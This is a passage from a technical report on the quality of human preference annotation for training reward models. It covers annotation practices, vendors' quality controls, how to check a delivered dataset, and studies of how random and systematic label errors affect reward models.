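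In 2023, Klie and colleagues published a broader analysis of 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 involved human annotation or validation. The table shows their figures alongside those for the 13 collections.

| Practice | Text datasets in the 2023 survey | The 13 preference collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualification test | 18% | At least 6 |
| Training | 18% | At least 4 |
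| Questions with known answers | 9% | At least 1 |
| Feedback on annotators' work | 8% | At least 4 |
| Agreement figure | About half | 7 |
| Statistical model of annotators | 1% of those with labels to combine | None known |

These preference projects seem to select and guide annotators more than creators of typical text datasets do, as expected given that most had large budgets or professional vendors. They are also a small group of famous projects, whereas the survey covered a broad set of conference papers. Both columns include only what collectors reported, so the true figures could be higher.

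The 1% represents only two works, though Klie and colleagues mention three elsewhere in the paper. Either way, hardly anyone used a method that statisticians had published in 1979. A weakness of the survey is that one researcher classified all the papers, though he went through them several times. He rated the quality management of 30% of them as subpar, and another researcher might have judged them differently. The finding that 52% mention no way of selecting, training or rewarding annotators depends less on his standards.

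### Why collectors skip steps

Cost is the most common reason for collecting only one label per comparison. OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled once to save money, and its summarization team had made a similar choice. According to the fixed-budget calculations, this is often the right choice. But cost does not explain why so few projects label even a small sample several times and publish the agreement rate, since doing so is inexpensive.

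Anthropic's researchers hoped that variety would make up for light checking. Community Alignment and PRISM were designed to record differences between people, which a majority vote would have erased. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test for such projects. That seems right for agreement between people, but these projects can still check whether each person gives the same answer twice.

Ji and colleagues say they did not demand more than 90% agreement from their vendor because perfect agreement was unrealistic and a vendor could not have provided it at a profit. They also thought demanding it might make annotators copy the researchers' own biases.

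Statistical aggregation needs several labels for the same comparisons, so it would have been of little use to most of these projects. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 had enough labels per comparison, but spread them over so many people that few pairs of annotators labeled the same comparisons. MultiPref looks like a better candidate because it has four labels for every comparison. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all.

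### What the leading labs disclose

Chalkidis examined the documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each, including who the annotators were, how the company prepared them and whether it filtered their labels. He found good information on any version only for GPT, Claude and Llama, and almost all of it dated from 2022 and 2023.

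The documents for later models contain much less:

- OpenAI published nothing further about how it selected or trained annotators after InstructGPT, up to and including GPT-5 in August 2025.
- Anthropic stated for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with data platforms, which hire and manage people to choose between responses and test for harmful behavior. It did not say how many people there were or how well they agreed.
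- Google said that it considers diversity of age, gender and ethnicity in "certain" projects, without making clear whether these include preference data.
- Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions human data from vendors combined with synthetic data.
- Alibaba listed the criteria for labeling in Qwen2.5, such as truthfulness and conciseness, but not who applied them.

This decline in disclosure does not show that the companies check their annotators less. Chalkidis suggests several explanations: competitive secrecy, more interest in reasoning and agents, a lack of anything new to describe, and the growing use of AI feedback. Outsiders cannot tell which matters most. Chalkidis also criticizes the companies for hiding the human labor involved.

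His audit ends in September 2025 and leaves out some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is a partial exception to the trend because it reports using three annotators per comparison. To learn how companies collect preferences for most leading models, readers still have to rely on papers from 2022 and 2023 or on public datasets that may not resemble the private ones.

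### How far AI has replaced human labels

Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose public preference datasets released between 2022 and 2025. Five use human labels, two use labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, and two mix both. So AI labels had become common by 2025 but had not replaced human ones.

Private data are harder to judge. Meta collected new human comparisons in every round of Llama 3's post-training. Its statement that "most of our training data is model-generated" refers to all the post-training data, including example responses. A dataset made up almost entirely of AI-written text can still have human labels, as HelpSteer3 does. Chalkidis could not establish whether companies used human preferences at all for the newest models he examined.

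Coyne notes that early studies found AI labels much cheaper than human labels and about as good for training, or better. AI labels also give developers more direct control over the standard for judging responses. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model judges responses by them. Developers, rather than annotators, therefore choose the standard, although the model still has to interpret the principles.

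*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and AI labels. The AI models received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with notes on each comparison, such as how subjective or controversial it was. They also saw up to eight similar comparisons from a trusted set. The developers replaced weaker models with newer ones as they became available. In such a system, a modest number of careful labels can guide a huge number of cheap ones, but an error in the trusted set can spread just as widely.

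High agreement between AI and people is the usual evidence that AI can safely replace human annotators. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, compared the two on 300 samples, where the verdict could be either response or a tie. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. A person and an AI model agreed around 80% of the time in some pairings, and the rate reached 90% in one. AI models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

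The 90% figure is about what a perfect judge would score. If people agree with each other 80% of the time and make independent errors, each is right about 89% of the time, so a perfect judge would match each of them at that rate. The model may have been nearly perfect, or it may have shared some of the annotator's mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers. With 300 samples, chance could also account for a few points.

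Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence because many of them learned from similar text, and some from each other's output, so they are likely to make the same errors. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 also chose the right response in only 86% of cases on RewardBench, a test for reward models, even though it had helped decide which responses counted as right.

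GPT-4 is now old, and current models are probably much better judges, especially of facts and code. But a more capable model still has no special knowledge of what a particular group of people would like, so it can't settle questions of taste. A developer can test AI labels for a given purpose by having several people independently judge a random sample, without seeing the AI's choices, and checking whether their disagreements with the AI lean in one direction.

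## What annotation vendors document and how to check a delivery

Annotation vendors supply annotators, the software they work in, or both. Six well-known vendors document their quality controls in very different levels of detail. Appen's *Glossary*, Labelbox's *Benchmark* and AWS's *Annotation consolidation*, a guide to Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth service, give exact rules and numbers. Scale AI's *Advanced settings* lists many controls but few default values. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* dates from 2023 and covers the company's older crowdsourcing platform. Surge AI names controls such as gold standards and entry exams, and asks customers to write in for details.

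Most of this documentation covers labeling in general, so a default that works for sorting photographs may not suit preference data. In the table, "not described" means the vendor's guides give no details.

| Vendor | Test items | Labels per item | Human review | How several labels become one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale AI | Yes, share not described | Buyer decides | Buyer sets the number of layers | A "consensus result", formula not described |
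| Surge AI | Yes, share not described | Several possible | Not described | Not described |
| Toloka (older platform) | At least 1% of tasks | Buyer decides | Mainly for tasks without fixed answers | Majority vote |
| Appen | Entry quiz, then usually one per page | 1 to 200 | On a sample, but only with one label per item | Highest total of trust scores |
| Labelbox | First five items, then a 10% chance for each | Buyer decides | Reviewer can choose the winning label | First label, unless a reviewer changes it |
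| SageMaker Ground Truth | Not described | 3, or 5 for drawing boxes on images | Not described | Statistical model of the workers |

### Defaults that affect the labels

Labelbox calculates how well annotators agree, but treats the first person's answer as the "consensus" unless a reviewer picks another. A buyer who orders three labels per comparison could therefore end up using only the first, with no gain in accuracy over ordering one. Labelbox can also turn consensus winners into test items in bulk, so other annotators could be graded against one person's choice.

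Appen and AWS both give more weight to better annotators, but their rules can produce opposite labels from the same votes. Appen adds up the trust scores of the annotators who chose each answer, according to *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*. A trust score reflects an annotator's results on test items, so this rule effectively weights votes by accuracy, which, as shown earlier, can favor the wrong answer. In an example from AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, two workers who are right 60% of the time call a bird an owl, and one who is right 80% of the time calls it a falcon. The falcon is more likely, but Appen's rule would choose "owl" by 1.2 to 0.8.

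With three annotators and two possible answers, Appen's rule overturns a majority only if the two people in the majority have a lower combined score than the third. This can't happen if everyone scores above 50%, so in practice the rule is a majority vote. The weights matter more when an even number of annotators split equally.

Appen also offers "dynamic judgments", which stop collecting labels once enough annotators agree. If the buyer set a minimum of two labels, a maximum of three and a requirement that two match, a third annotator would judge only the comparisons that split the first two, as in the plan described earlier. The buyer must choose these settings before work starts. Jobs with several labels per item can't use Appen's built-in loop of review, feedback and rework. A buyer can still send finished work to a separate review job, but can't use that job to return it to the original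 annotator.

Ground Truth has no ready-made task for comparing two responses. A buyer could set up each comparison as a text classification task with two categories, or supply a custom rule for combining the labels. But AWS no longer accepts new customers for the service, and existing customers can no longer recruit workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited some of its 2022 annotators. That marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026).

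### How vendors use test items

Labelbox's five opening tests can catch early on any annotators who have misunderstood the task. An annotator who continues to 200 comparisons would see about 25 tests in total, if the buyer has prepared that many. If the buyer has prepared only five, there are no tests after the opening. An annotator who knows about the fixed opening can also work carefully on the first five items and then rush.

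Toloka's minimum of 1% test items is very low for preference data. At that rate, an annotator would see five test items in 500 comparisons, which take about 40 hours at five minutes each. Toloka recommended combining test items with other rules, such as suspending people who finish three out of ten assignments faster than anyone could do them properly.

Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes how buyers can show or hide the answers to test items. Normally annotators see the correct answer and the reason for it, which helps them learn but also lets them share answers. If the buyer hides the answer, annotators don't learn that the item was a test. Annotators can contest items whose answers they have seen. If the buyer then corrects the answer key, Appen updates their scores, and people who failed because of the error can return to work. Letting annotators contest answers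 is useful for preference data, where the buyer's own answer may be debatable.

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test items per job, because each annotator can see an item only once. It also recommends accepting more than one answer when a question is partly subjective. On a graded scale, a buyer could accept both "better" and "slightly better" for the same response, but accepting either response as the better one would make the test impossible to fail. The guide also advises balancing the correct answers. For comparisons, the first response should be correct in half the tests, so that someone who always chooses the first cannot do well.

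Scale AI, which was already using hidden test items for OpenAI in 2019, prefers harder ones. Its *Rapid Quality* describes a healthy set as one in which accuracy on most items is around 70–80%. Such items may represent the full range of the work, but removing people from a preference project for failing them is risky. If a careful annotator passes 75% of them, a rule that removes anyone who fails at least two of five would remove that annotator 37% of the time.

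Vendors also differ in what they do with the earlier work of annotators who fail quality checks. An older Appen guide, *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, describes discarding all their answers. On Toloka's older platform, banned annotators' answers stayed in the database and could reach the final dataset unless the customer turned on a rule to have the work redone.

### Review by people and by AI

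Scale AI lets buyers add review layers and send low-confidence items through an extra one. Its older guide, *Add Review Levels*, generally recommends a single layer that covers every task, plus manager audits of 10–20%. Another Scale AI product supports two levels of auditing, and the annotator and both auditors must be different people.

Scale AI also promotes annotators to reviewer, or removes them, according to their percentile. Percentiles only compare annotators with each other, so removing the bottom tenth would cut people from even an excellent team and keep most of a poor one. A buyer who uses percentiles also needs a fixed standard, such as a minimum score on test items.

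AI models now do much of the checking. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which AI agents check every annotation against the project's rules and human experts review the unusual cases. Other agents look for text that a language model probably wrote and for behavior that suggests low effort. At Toloka, a language model checks every output, and human review is optional. The buyer first completes a few tasks to show the model what good work looks like.

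AI checks work well for explicit rules, such as whether an annotator's explanation mentions the response they chose. They are riskier when the AI also judges which response is better. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A and 40 prefer B. If the AI reviewer also prefers A and rejects half of the labels for B, the remaining labels favor A by 60 to 20, which raises A's share from 60% to 75%. A buyer who wants human preferences should ask whether the AI reviewer can reject a choice or only a poor explanation.

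### Marketing claims and measured effects

Scale AI says that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. It does not publish the data behind this figure or explain what customers check before accepting a delivery. The figure covers many kinds of work, and acceptance probably means that a delivery passed a review. That is a much easier standard than customers independently reaching the same preferences as the annotators, which can't be happening 97% of the time because even experts usually agree with each other much less often than that.

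Toloka's *AI data needs a full‑cycle quality management system* advertises a five-stage process that follows several international standards, including ISO 9001. ISO 9001 covers how an organization manages quality, so following it doesn't show how accurate the labels are. Toloka also reports 88% accuracy on a public image dataset and 89% on movie reviews, both using Dawid-Skene estimation. Without majority-vote results for the same labels, a reader can't tell how much Dawid-Skene helped.

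AWS has published such a comparison, though only on 302 photographs of birds. With five workers per photograph, its version of Dawid-Skene estimation labeled 273 correctly, compared with 272 for majority voting. The benefit was clearer with two workers per photograph, when the method made 20% fewer errors than a single worker. It can improve on a single worker because it estimates which of the two is more reliable. AWS says that the photographs were fairly easy and that it saw larger differences on some other datasets.

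Unlike a question about a bird's name, a question about preference may have no correct answer. Vendors' own measurements of how their controls affect preference data are hard to find, so customers' accounts are often more useful.

### What customers report

For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, on top of automated checks. NVIDIA, a large customer working with an established vendor, still considered its own check necessary, and its researchers inspected the data and removed annotations that did not meet their criteria. *HelpSteer2* had the same minimum of two reviews. Neither project left a random part of the data unreviewed, so their results don't measure the effect of the reviews.

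HelpSteer2 also shows why buyers should read the pricing terms. NVIDIA and Scale AI together excluded about half of all annotations. If a buyer pays for every annotation collected, excluding half doubles the cost of each usable one.

Butenko's *Modeling human preference* describes a 2025 project, supported by Toloka, that collected preferences for 1,242 pairs of responses. Annotators first completed five training tasks and received detailed feedback on each. They then judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, and wrote a reason for every choice. The project limited annotators to 30 tasks a day because some were doing far more than others. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes, so the limit affected only people who worked close to a full day, between 5 and 7.5 hours. Butenko does not say how many people judged each pair or how often they agreed.

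Sometimes a customer doesn't receive the number of labels it ordered. One customer wrote on AWS's support forum that they had ordered three labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers, but that only a very small share of the items, and sometimes none, had three when the job finished. This one account doesn't show how common the problem was, but any buyer can check for it by counting the labels on each item.

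HelpSteer3 gives a rare view of two vendors working on one dataset. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and code comparisons, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual ones. As mentioned earlier, the multilingual scores cluster around zero, while the others have peaks near −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, while Translated's annotators more often hedge.
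- The multilingual prompts may have been easier. They came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared before April 2023, when models were weaker, especially in languages other than English. Users may have kept their requests simple, which would leave smaller differences between the responses.

Other comparisons in NVIDIA's data offer some support for each explanation. The code prompts came from the same collection of conversations as the multilingual ones, yet the code scores have two peaks. This points to the vendor, although differences in quality may be easier to see in code. But HelpSteer2-Preference also took most of its prompts from that collection, and its scores have a single peak near zero. If Scale AI's annotators supplied those scores, as they did the ratings in HelpSteer2, the vendor's training can't be the whole explanation unless it changed between the two projects.

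The multilingual scores also had a lower weighted kappa, at 0.857 compared with at least 0.894 for the other groups. This is poor evidence that Translated's annotators were less careful, because scores that bunch near the middle vary less, which can lower kappa even when annotators are equally careful.

A buyer with two vendors can test the first explanation by having both judge the same few hundred comparisons. The result matters most if training uses the strength of each preference, as it did for Llama 2. Labels from the vendor whose annotators report stronger preferences would then have more influence on the reward model, even if those annotators were no more certain.

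### Checking a delivery

The best time to arrange a check is before signing the contract. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide from a company that sells annotation software, recommends a paid pilot of 200 to 500 comparisons that resemble those in the full project. It suggests asking the vendor what share of the work reviewers check, who the reviewers are, and what gets an annotator removed. It also advises buyers to read the annotators' instructions along with any agreement figure, since annotators who all judge by length or a confident tone will agree closely.

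The guide treats a kappa below about 0.6 as a sign that annotators understood the task differently. This threshold is too strict for unfiltered preference data. For a choice between two responses, a kappa of 0.6 usually means 80% agreement, while OpenAI's annotators agreed on about 72% of comparisons in 2020. A vendor could meet the threshold by discarding difficult comparisons. Selecting labels for agreement raises kappa even when the labels are no better.

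Buyers should therefore ask for every individual label, including those the vendor rejected, along with:

- an identifier for each annotator, which can be a code instead of a name
- the time each annotator spent and the order in which they saw the responses
- the rule that turned the individual labels into the final one

A buyer can realistically ask for individual judgments and who made them. Appen's software, for example, can show each judgment in a separate row with its contributor. The buyer can then calculate agreement before filtering, count the labels on each comparison and check whether a few people made most of the judgments.

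The next step is to relabel a random sample. The buyer draws 200 comparisons from the whole delivery, hides the vendor's labels, shuffles the order of the responses, and has two of its own experts judge them separately. At five minutes per comparison, this takes each expert about 17 hours. Suppose that the first expert agrees with the vendor's final label on 70% of the comparisons. The 95% margin of error is:

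margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

Here, a is the agreement rate and n is the number of comparisons. With a at 0.70 and n at 200, the margin is about 6 points, so the agreement rate for the whole delivery is probably between 64% and 76%. Halving the margin would take 800 comparisons.

Whether 70% is good depends on how often the buyer's experts agree with each other. If they agree on 95%, the delivery has a serious problem or the vendor misunderstood the instructions. If they agree on 73%, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2020, the vendor's labels may be nearly as good as the experts'. The earlier formula for independent errors gives a rough idea of accuracy:

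1. Agreement of 73% between two equally good experts implies that each is right about 84% of the time.
2. For the vendor's labels to match such an expert on 70% of comparisons, they have to be right about 80% of the time.
3. At the ends of the margin, 64% and 76%, the vendor's accuracy would be about 71% or 88%.

A sample of 200 is therefore enough to identify a very bad delivery, but not to distinguish a fairly good one from an excellent one. The experts' 73% would also have a margin of error of about six points if it came from the same sample, which makes the estimate even less precise.

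A buyer who sets a pass mark should allow for these margins. If the buyer checks a sample of 200 and rejects any delivery with less than 65% agreement, a delivery with a true agreement rate of 70% will fail about one time in twenty, and one with a true rate of 60% will pass about one time in twelve. With a pass mark of 70%, the buyer would reject nearly half of all deliveries whose true rate was exactly 70%.

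Position bias is easier to detect because the check doesn't require experts. If the buyer randomizes the order of the responses before sending them out, annotators should choose the first one about half the time. With 10,000 comparisons, a first-response share outside 49–51% is unlikely to be due to chance. For a single annotator with 200 comparisons, the range is about 43–57%.

Wang and colleagues did a similar check with the average score in HelpSteer3. For the code comparisons it was −0.128, a slight lean towards the first response. They consider this small, which it is on a scale from −3 to 3, but with 8,857 comparisons it is about six standard errors from zero and almost certainly not due to chance. They note that the cause could be annotators' habits or stronger models appearing first more often. Randomizing the order for each comparison removes the second possibility.

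Length has no equivalent of the 50% rule, because longer responses are sometimes better. The correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score was 0.08 in HelpSteer2 and 0.20 in the first HelpSteer dataset. The drop could mean that annotators became less impressed by length, but the two datasets also used responses from different models.

The relabeled sample gives a better test. If an expert disagrees with the vendor's annotators on 60 of the 200 comparisons, and the annotators favor length no more than the expert does, they should have chosen the longer response in about half of the 60. If they chose it in 42, they favor length more than the expert does, since a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The expert could still share some of that bias.

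If a delivery fails, the buyer should read the disagreements before asking for corrections, because annotators would repeat the same errors if the instructions were unclear. The contract should specify who pays for redoing the work. Scale AI has a setting to have rejected work redone automatically at a 50% surcharge, and Appen's software returns a rejected item to the original annotator at most twice.

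## Effects on reward models

Random errors in the labels mostly make a reward model's scores less decisive, and a developer can compensate by collecting more data. Systematic errors can make the model prefer the wrong response, and more data with the same bias does not correct this. Studies of strict curation seem to contradict each other, partly because their data contain different mixtures of random and systematic errors.

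### What each kind of error does to the scores

Suppose that 90% of careful readers prefer response A to response B, and that one label in five flips at random. The share of labels that A receives is:

share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If the true preference for A over B is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, A receives 74% of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on enough of these labels would score A about 1.05 points above B, compared with 2.20 without flips. A would still have the higher score at any flip rate below 50%.

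A team would produce 20% flips if 40% of its annotators tossed a coin. If the same 40% always chose the longer response instead, and A was the shorter one, A would receive only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the labels. The table shows the score gap in favor of the shorter response in three cases:

| Careful readers who prefer the shorter response | Gap if everyone is careful | Gap if 40% toss a coin | Gap if 40% choose the longer response |
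| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.71 |

Random labeling doesn't change the order or sign of the three gaps. The length bias reverses the preference whenever fewer than 83% of careful readers favor the shorter response.

By the earlier rule of thumb, random flips at rate e reduce the information in a dataset to (1 − 2e)² of its original amount. A developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same precision with 20% flips, and about six times as many with 30%. Collecting more comparisons would not correct the last column.

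These calculations are for an ideal model with unlimited data, and real reward models do not follow them exactly. *Diverging Preferences* found that the gap between the scores that reward models give two responses is about as large when annotators are split as when the choice is clear-cut.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random error by flipping labels in an existing dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) with four datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected from the calculation above.

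Reporting a reward model's accuracy as a percentage of its best accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half of all comparisons right. If the best accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 95% of it has lost less than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 79% is right only 55% of the time and has lost about three quarters of that advantage.

Label errors can also do some damage without showing up in accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two reward models of very different sizes. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

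Wu then tested the reward models on best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. The scores that each reward model gave its own picks still rose with the number of responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

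Random errors in the labels can also leave a reward model more dependent on a shortcut such as length. In the same experiment, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when 50% of them were flipped at random, which made the labels uninformative.

Wu also targeted which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the clearest comparisons left most of the signal intact, while flipping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. This is surprising because flipping a 90% preference ought to do more harm than flipping a 55% one. Wu attributes the result to close comparisons providing much of what a reward model learns. The result held for both models, but it comes from a single dataset, and researchers should repeat it on others before developers rely on it.

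All these experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. If the original labels are 83% accurate, flipping 30% of them leaves 37% wrong. The experiments show how much worse a reward model gets when its labels get worse, but improving the labels could change it by a different amount.

### Random flips compared with length bias

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error directly, again on Anthropic's data. The models in this test learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a score for each response, so researchers can check how often the preferred response scores higher. The table gives that accuracy for DPO and two variants, Dr.DPO and GAPO, when labels flipped at random and when the flips depended on length:

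| Method | No flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

When 20% of labels were flipped, random errors lowered ranking accuracy by at most two points, while length-dependent errors lowered it by 8 to 17. With length-dependent errors, Dr.DPO fell below 50%, so it ranked more pairs backwards than correctly. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since ordinary DPO did worse with 10% length-dependent flips (51.7%) than with 20%, but the gap between the two kinds of error is much larger.

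Some systematic errors do less harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a uniform shift in graded labels, as happens when all annotators use a scale too generously. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. A model can tolerate an error that is the same for every comparison more easily than one that depends on a feature of the responses. Still, the worst shift lowered accuracy nearly as much as replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones, which gave 80.4%.

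### Filtering out weak labels

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that filtering out labels likely to be unreliable generally made their reward model less accurate. Annotators had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers worked out, for each annotator, the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' own labels 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing annotators with low agreement rates did not help either.

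A rough calculation suggests why. Give each label a value of 2p − 1, where p is the chance that it is right. For labels of mixed accuracy, the rule of thumb becomes:

information ≈ (sum of the values)² / number of labels

Adding a few weaker labels increases the total as long as their value is more than half the average. If the average label is 83% accurate, a weaker one is worth keeping when it is right at least two thirds of the time. The lowest rate of agreement with a researcher in the summarization project was about 65%. If the researcher was right 83% of the time, the labeler was right about 73% of the time, so even those labels were worth keeping. This calculation assumes that errors are random.

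Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence labels hurt reward model accuracy, but they did not publish the figures, so readers can't tell by how much. They still used only high-confidence labels to choose between reward models, because they wanted a clean measurement.

Labels that are wrong more often than right can make a reward model worse than guessing. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted a training set into ten equal groups by estimated strength of preference and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, so many of those labels must have been backwards. Models trained on the next groups learned almost nothing, and the remaining groups were useful. The group with the strongest preferences did not produce the best model.

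### High, low and mixed agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted comparisons by how much human annotators agreed on them. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the 2020 summarization data, using only comparisons with more than one label. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's spread of agreement, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

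The spread gave the most accurate reward model and low agreement clearly the least accurate. The researchers then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlation with each quality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
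| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor found that reward models trained only on pairs with high annotator agreement did best on factual consistency, but models trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels did better on coherence and relevance. People agree most when one response is obviously better, and Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model trained only on such pairs can learn superficial signs of quality. When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the model trained on the spread also led to summaries with the most word overlap with human-written ones.

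The spread's advantage over the random sample is hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets were very similar, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69, so small differences in the data or the training run can matter a lot. The test set was also a random sample of the same data, which favors training sets with a similar mix. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing because it came last on every measure.

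### Consistent or varied preference strength

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They argue that a single label treats a 60% preference and a 95% preference alike, as if both were certain. In their analysis, the resulting error in the training loss is proportional to:

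Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²

Here p is the true preference for the chosen response, E(p) is its average over the dataset and Var(p) is its variance. If every preference is 90%, the expression equals 0.01. If half are 90% and half are 60%, it equals 0.085. Strong, uniform preferences are therefore best by this measure. But the measure treats each comparison separately, whereas a reward model can learn from many similar comparisons that a preference is weak.

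In their experiments, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, used it to estimate the score gap for every comparison, and trained new reward models on those with the largest gaps. They then used each new model to train a language model, and GPT-4 judged how often its responses beat the preferred ones in the dataset. The best filtered sets kept 40% to 60% of the data:

| Language model | All comparisons | Best filtered set | Best random set |
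| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 75% | 69% |

Filtering improved the win rate for all three models, by 5 to 11 points. Some of this gain probably comes from reporting the best of several filter settings, since for Mistral even the best random subset beat the full dataset by more than four points. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary human labels hardly changed. A filter based on a reward model may also keep comparisons that fit the model's own biases, and GPT-4 may share some of those biases.

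Lin and colleagues' findings differ less from Gooding and Mansoor's than they appear to. Lin and colleagues also found that filtering too heavily made results worse, and they suspect the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference. Their filtered sets still had tens of thousands of comparisons. Anthropic's labels matched researchers' judgments only about 63% of the time, so the weakest of them were probably worse than the weakest in the summarization data, where filtering did not help.

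A developer can also use agreement without discarding any data. In simulations with known preferences, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by the annotator's response time, an indirect sign of preference strength, and matched the performance of ordinary training while using only 61% to 83% as much data.

### Stricter curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

The best evidence for careful human work comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Its developers began with a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several tests. They then had the same annotators check three sets of comparisons in three different ways and trained a model with each set:

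| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes on each comparison as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes gave the type of task, how subjective and controversial it was, what a good response would need, and a guideline for judging it. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run code, but they made the final decision themselves.

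Each method used a different set of comparisons. The developers had checked beforehand whether the three sets produced similar reward models, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain human checking is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and the 0.7-point step from 0.4 to 1.1 is barely larger than those initial differences. The 3.2-point gain is much more convincing. The experiment covered only one round of curation, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

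The full protocol also changed several things at once, so the result does not show whether search, code execution or advice from an AI model helped most. The project had fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they could not decide, so part of the gain could come from choosing easier comparisons.

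A longer experiment followed the scores over eight rounds of curation:

| Treatment of the data | At the start | After eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated comparisons hardly improved the results, while adding curated comparisons kept improving them. A reward model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which was far larger.

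Reversing the rejected labels produced a gain of four points. If those labels had been random, reversing them would have made no difference, so many must have been backwards. In a later, automated stage, people who checked a sample of reversed labels agreed with the reversal 92% of the time.

The developers collected this data from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of it included AI-written prompts or responses. Correcting such a collection may bring larger gains than adding checks to a project that already has trained annotators.

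### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's first two HelpSteer datasets seem to offer a striking case for better annotation. *HelpSteer2* reports that the same base model, Llama 3 70B, scored 66.1 on RewardBench after training on the first dataset and 88.8 after training on the second. The first had one annotator per response and the second at least three. But the gain was very uneven:

| RewardBench category | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
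| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.3 | 91.3 |
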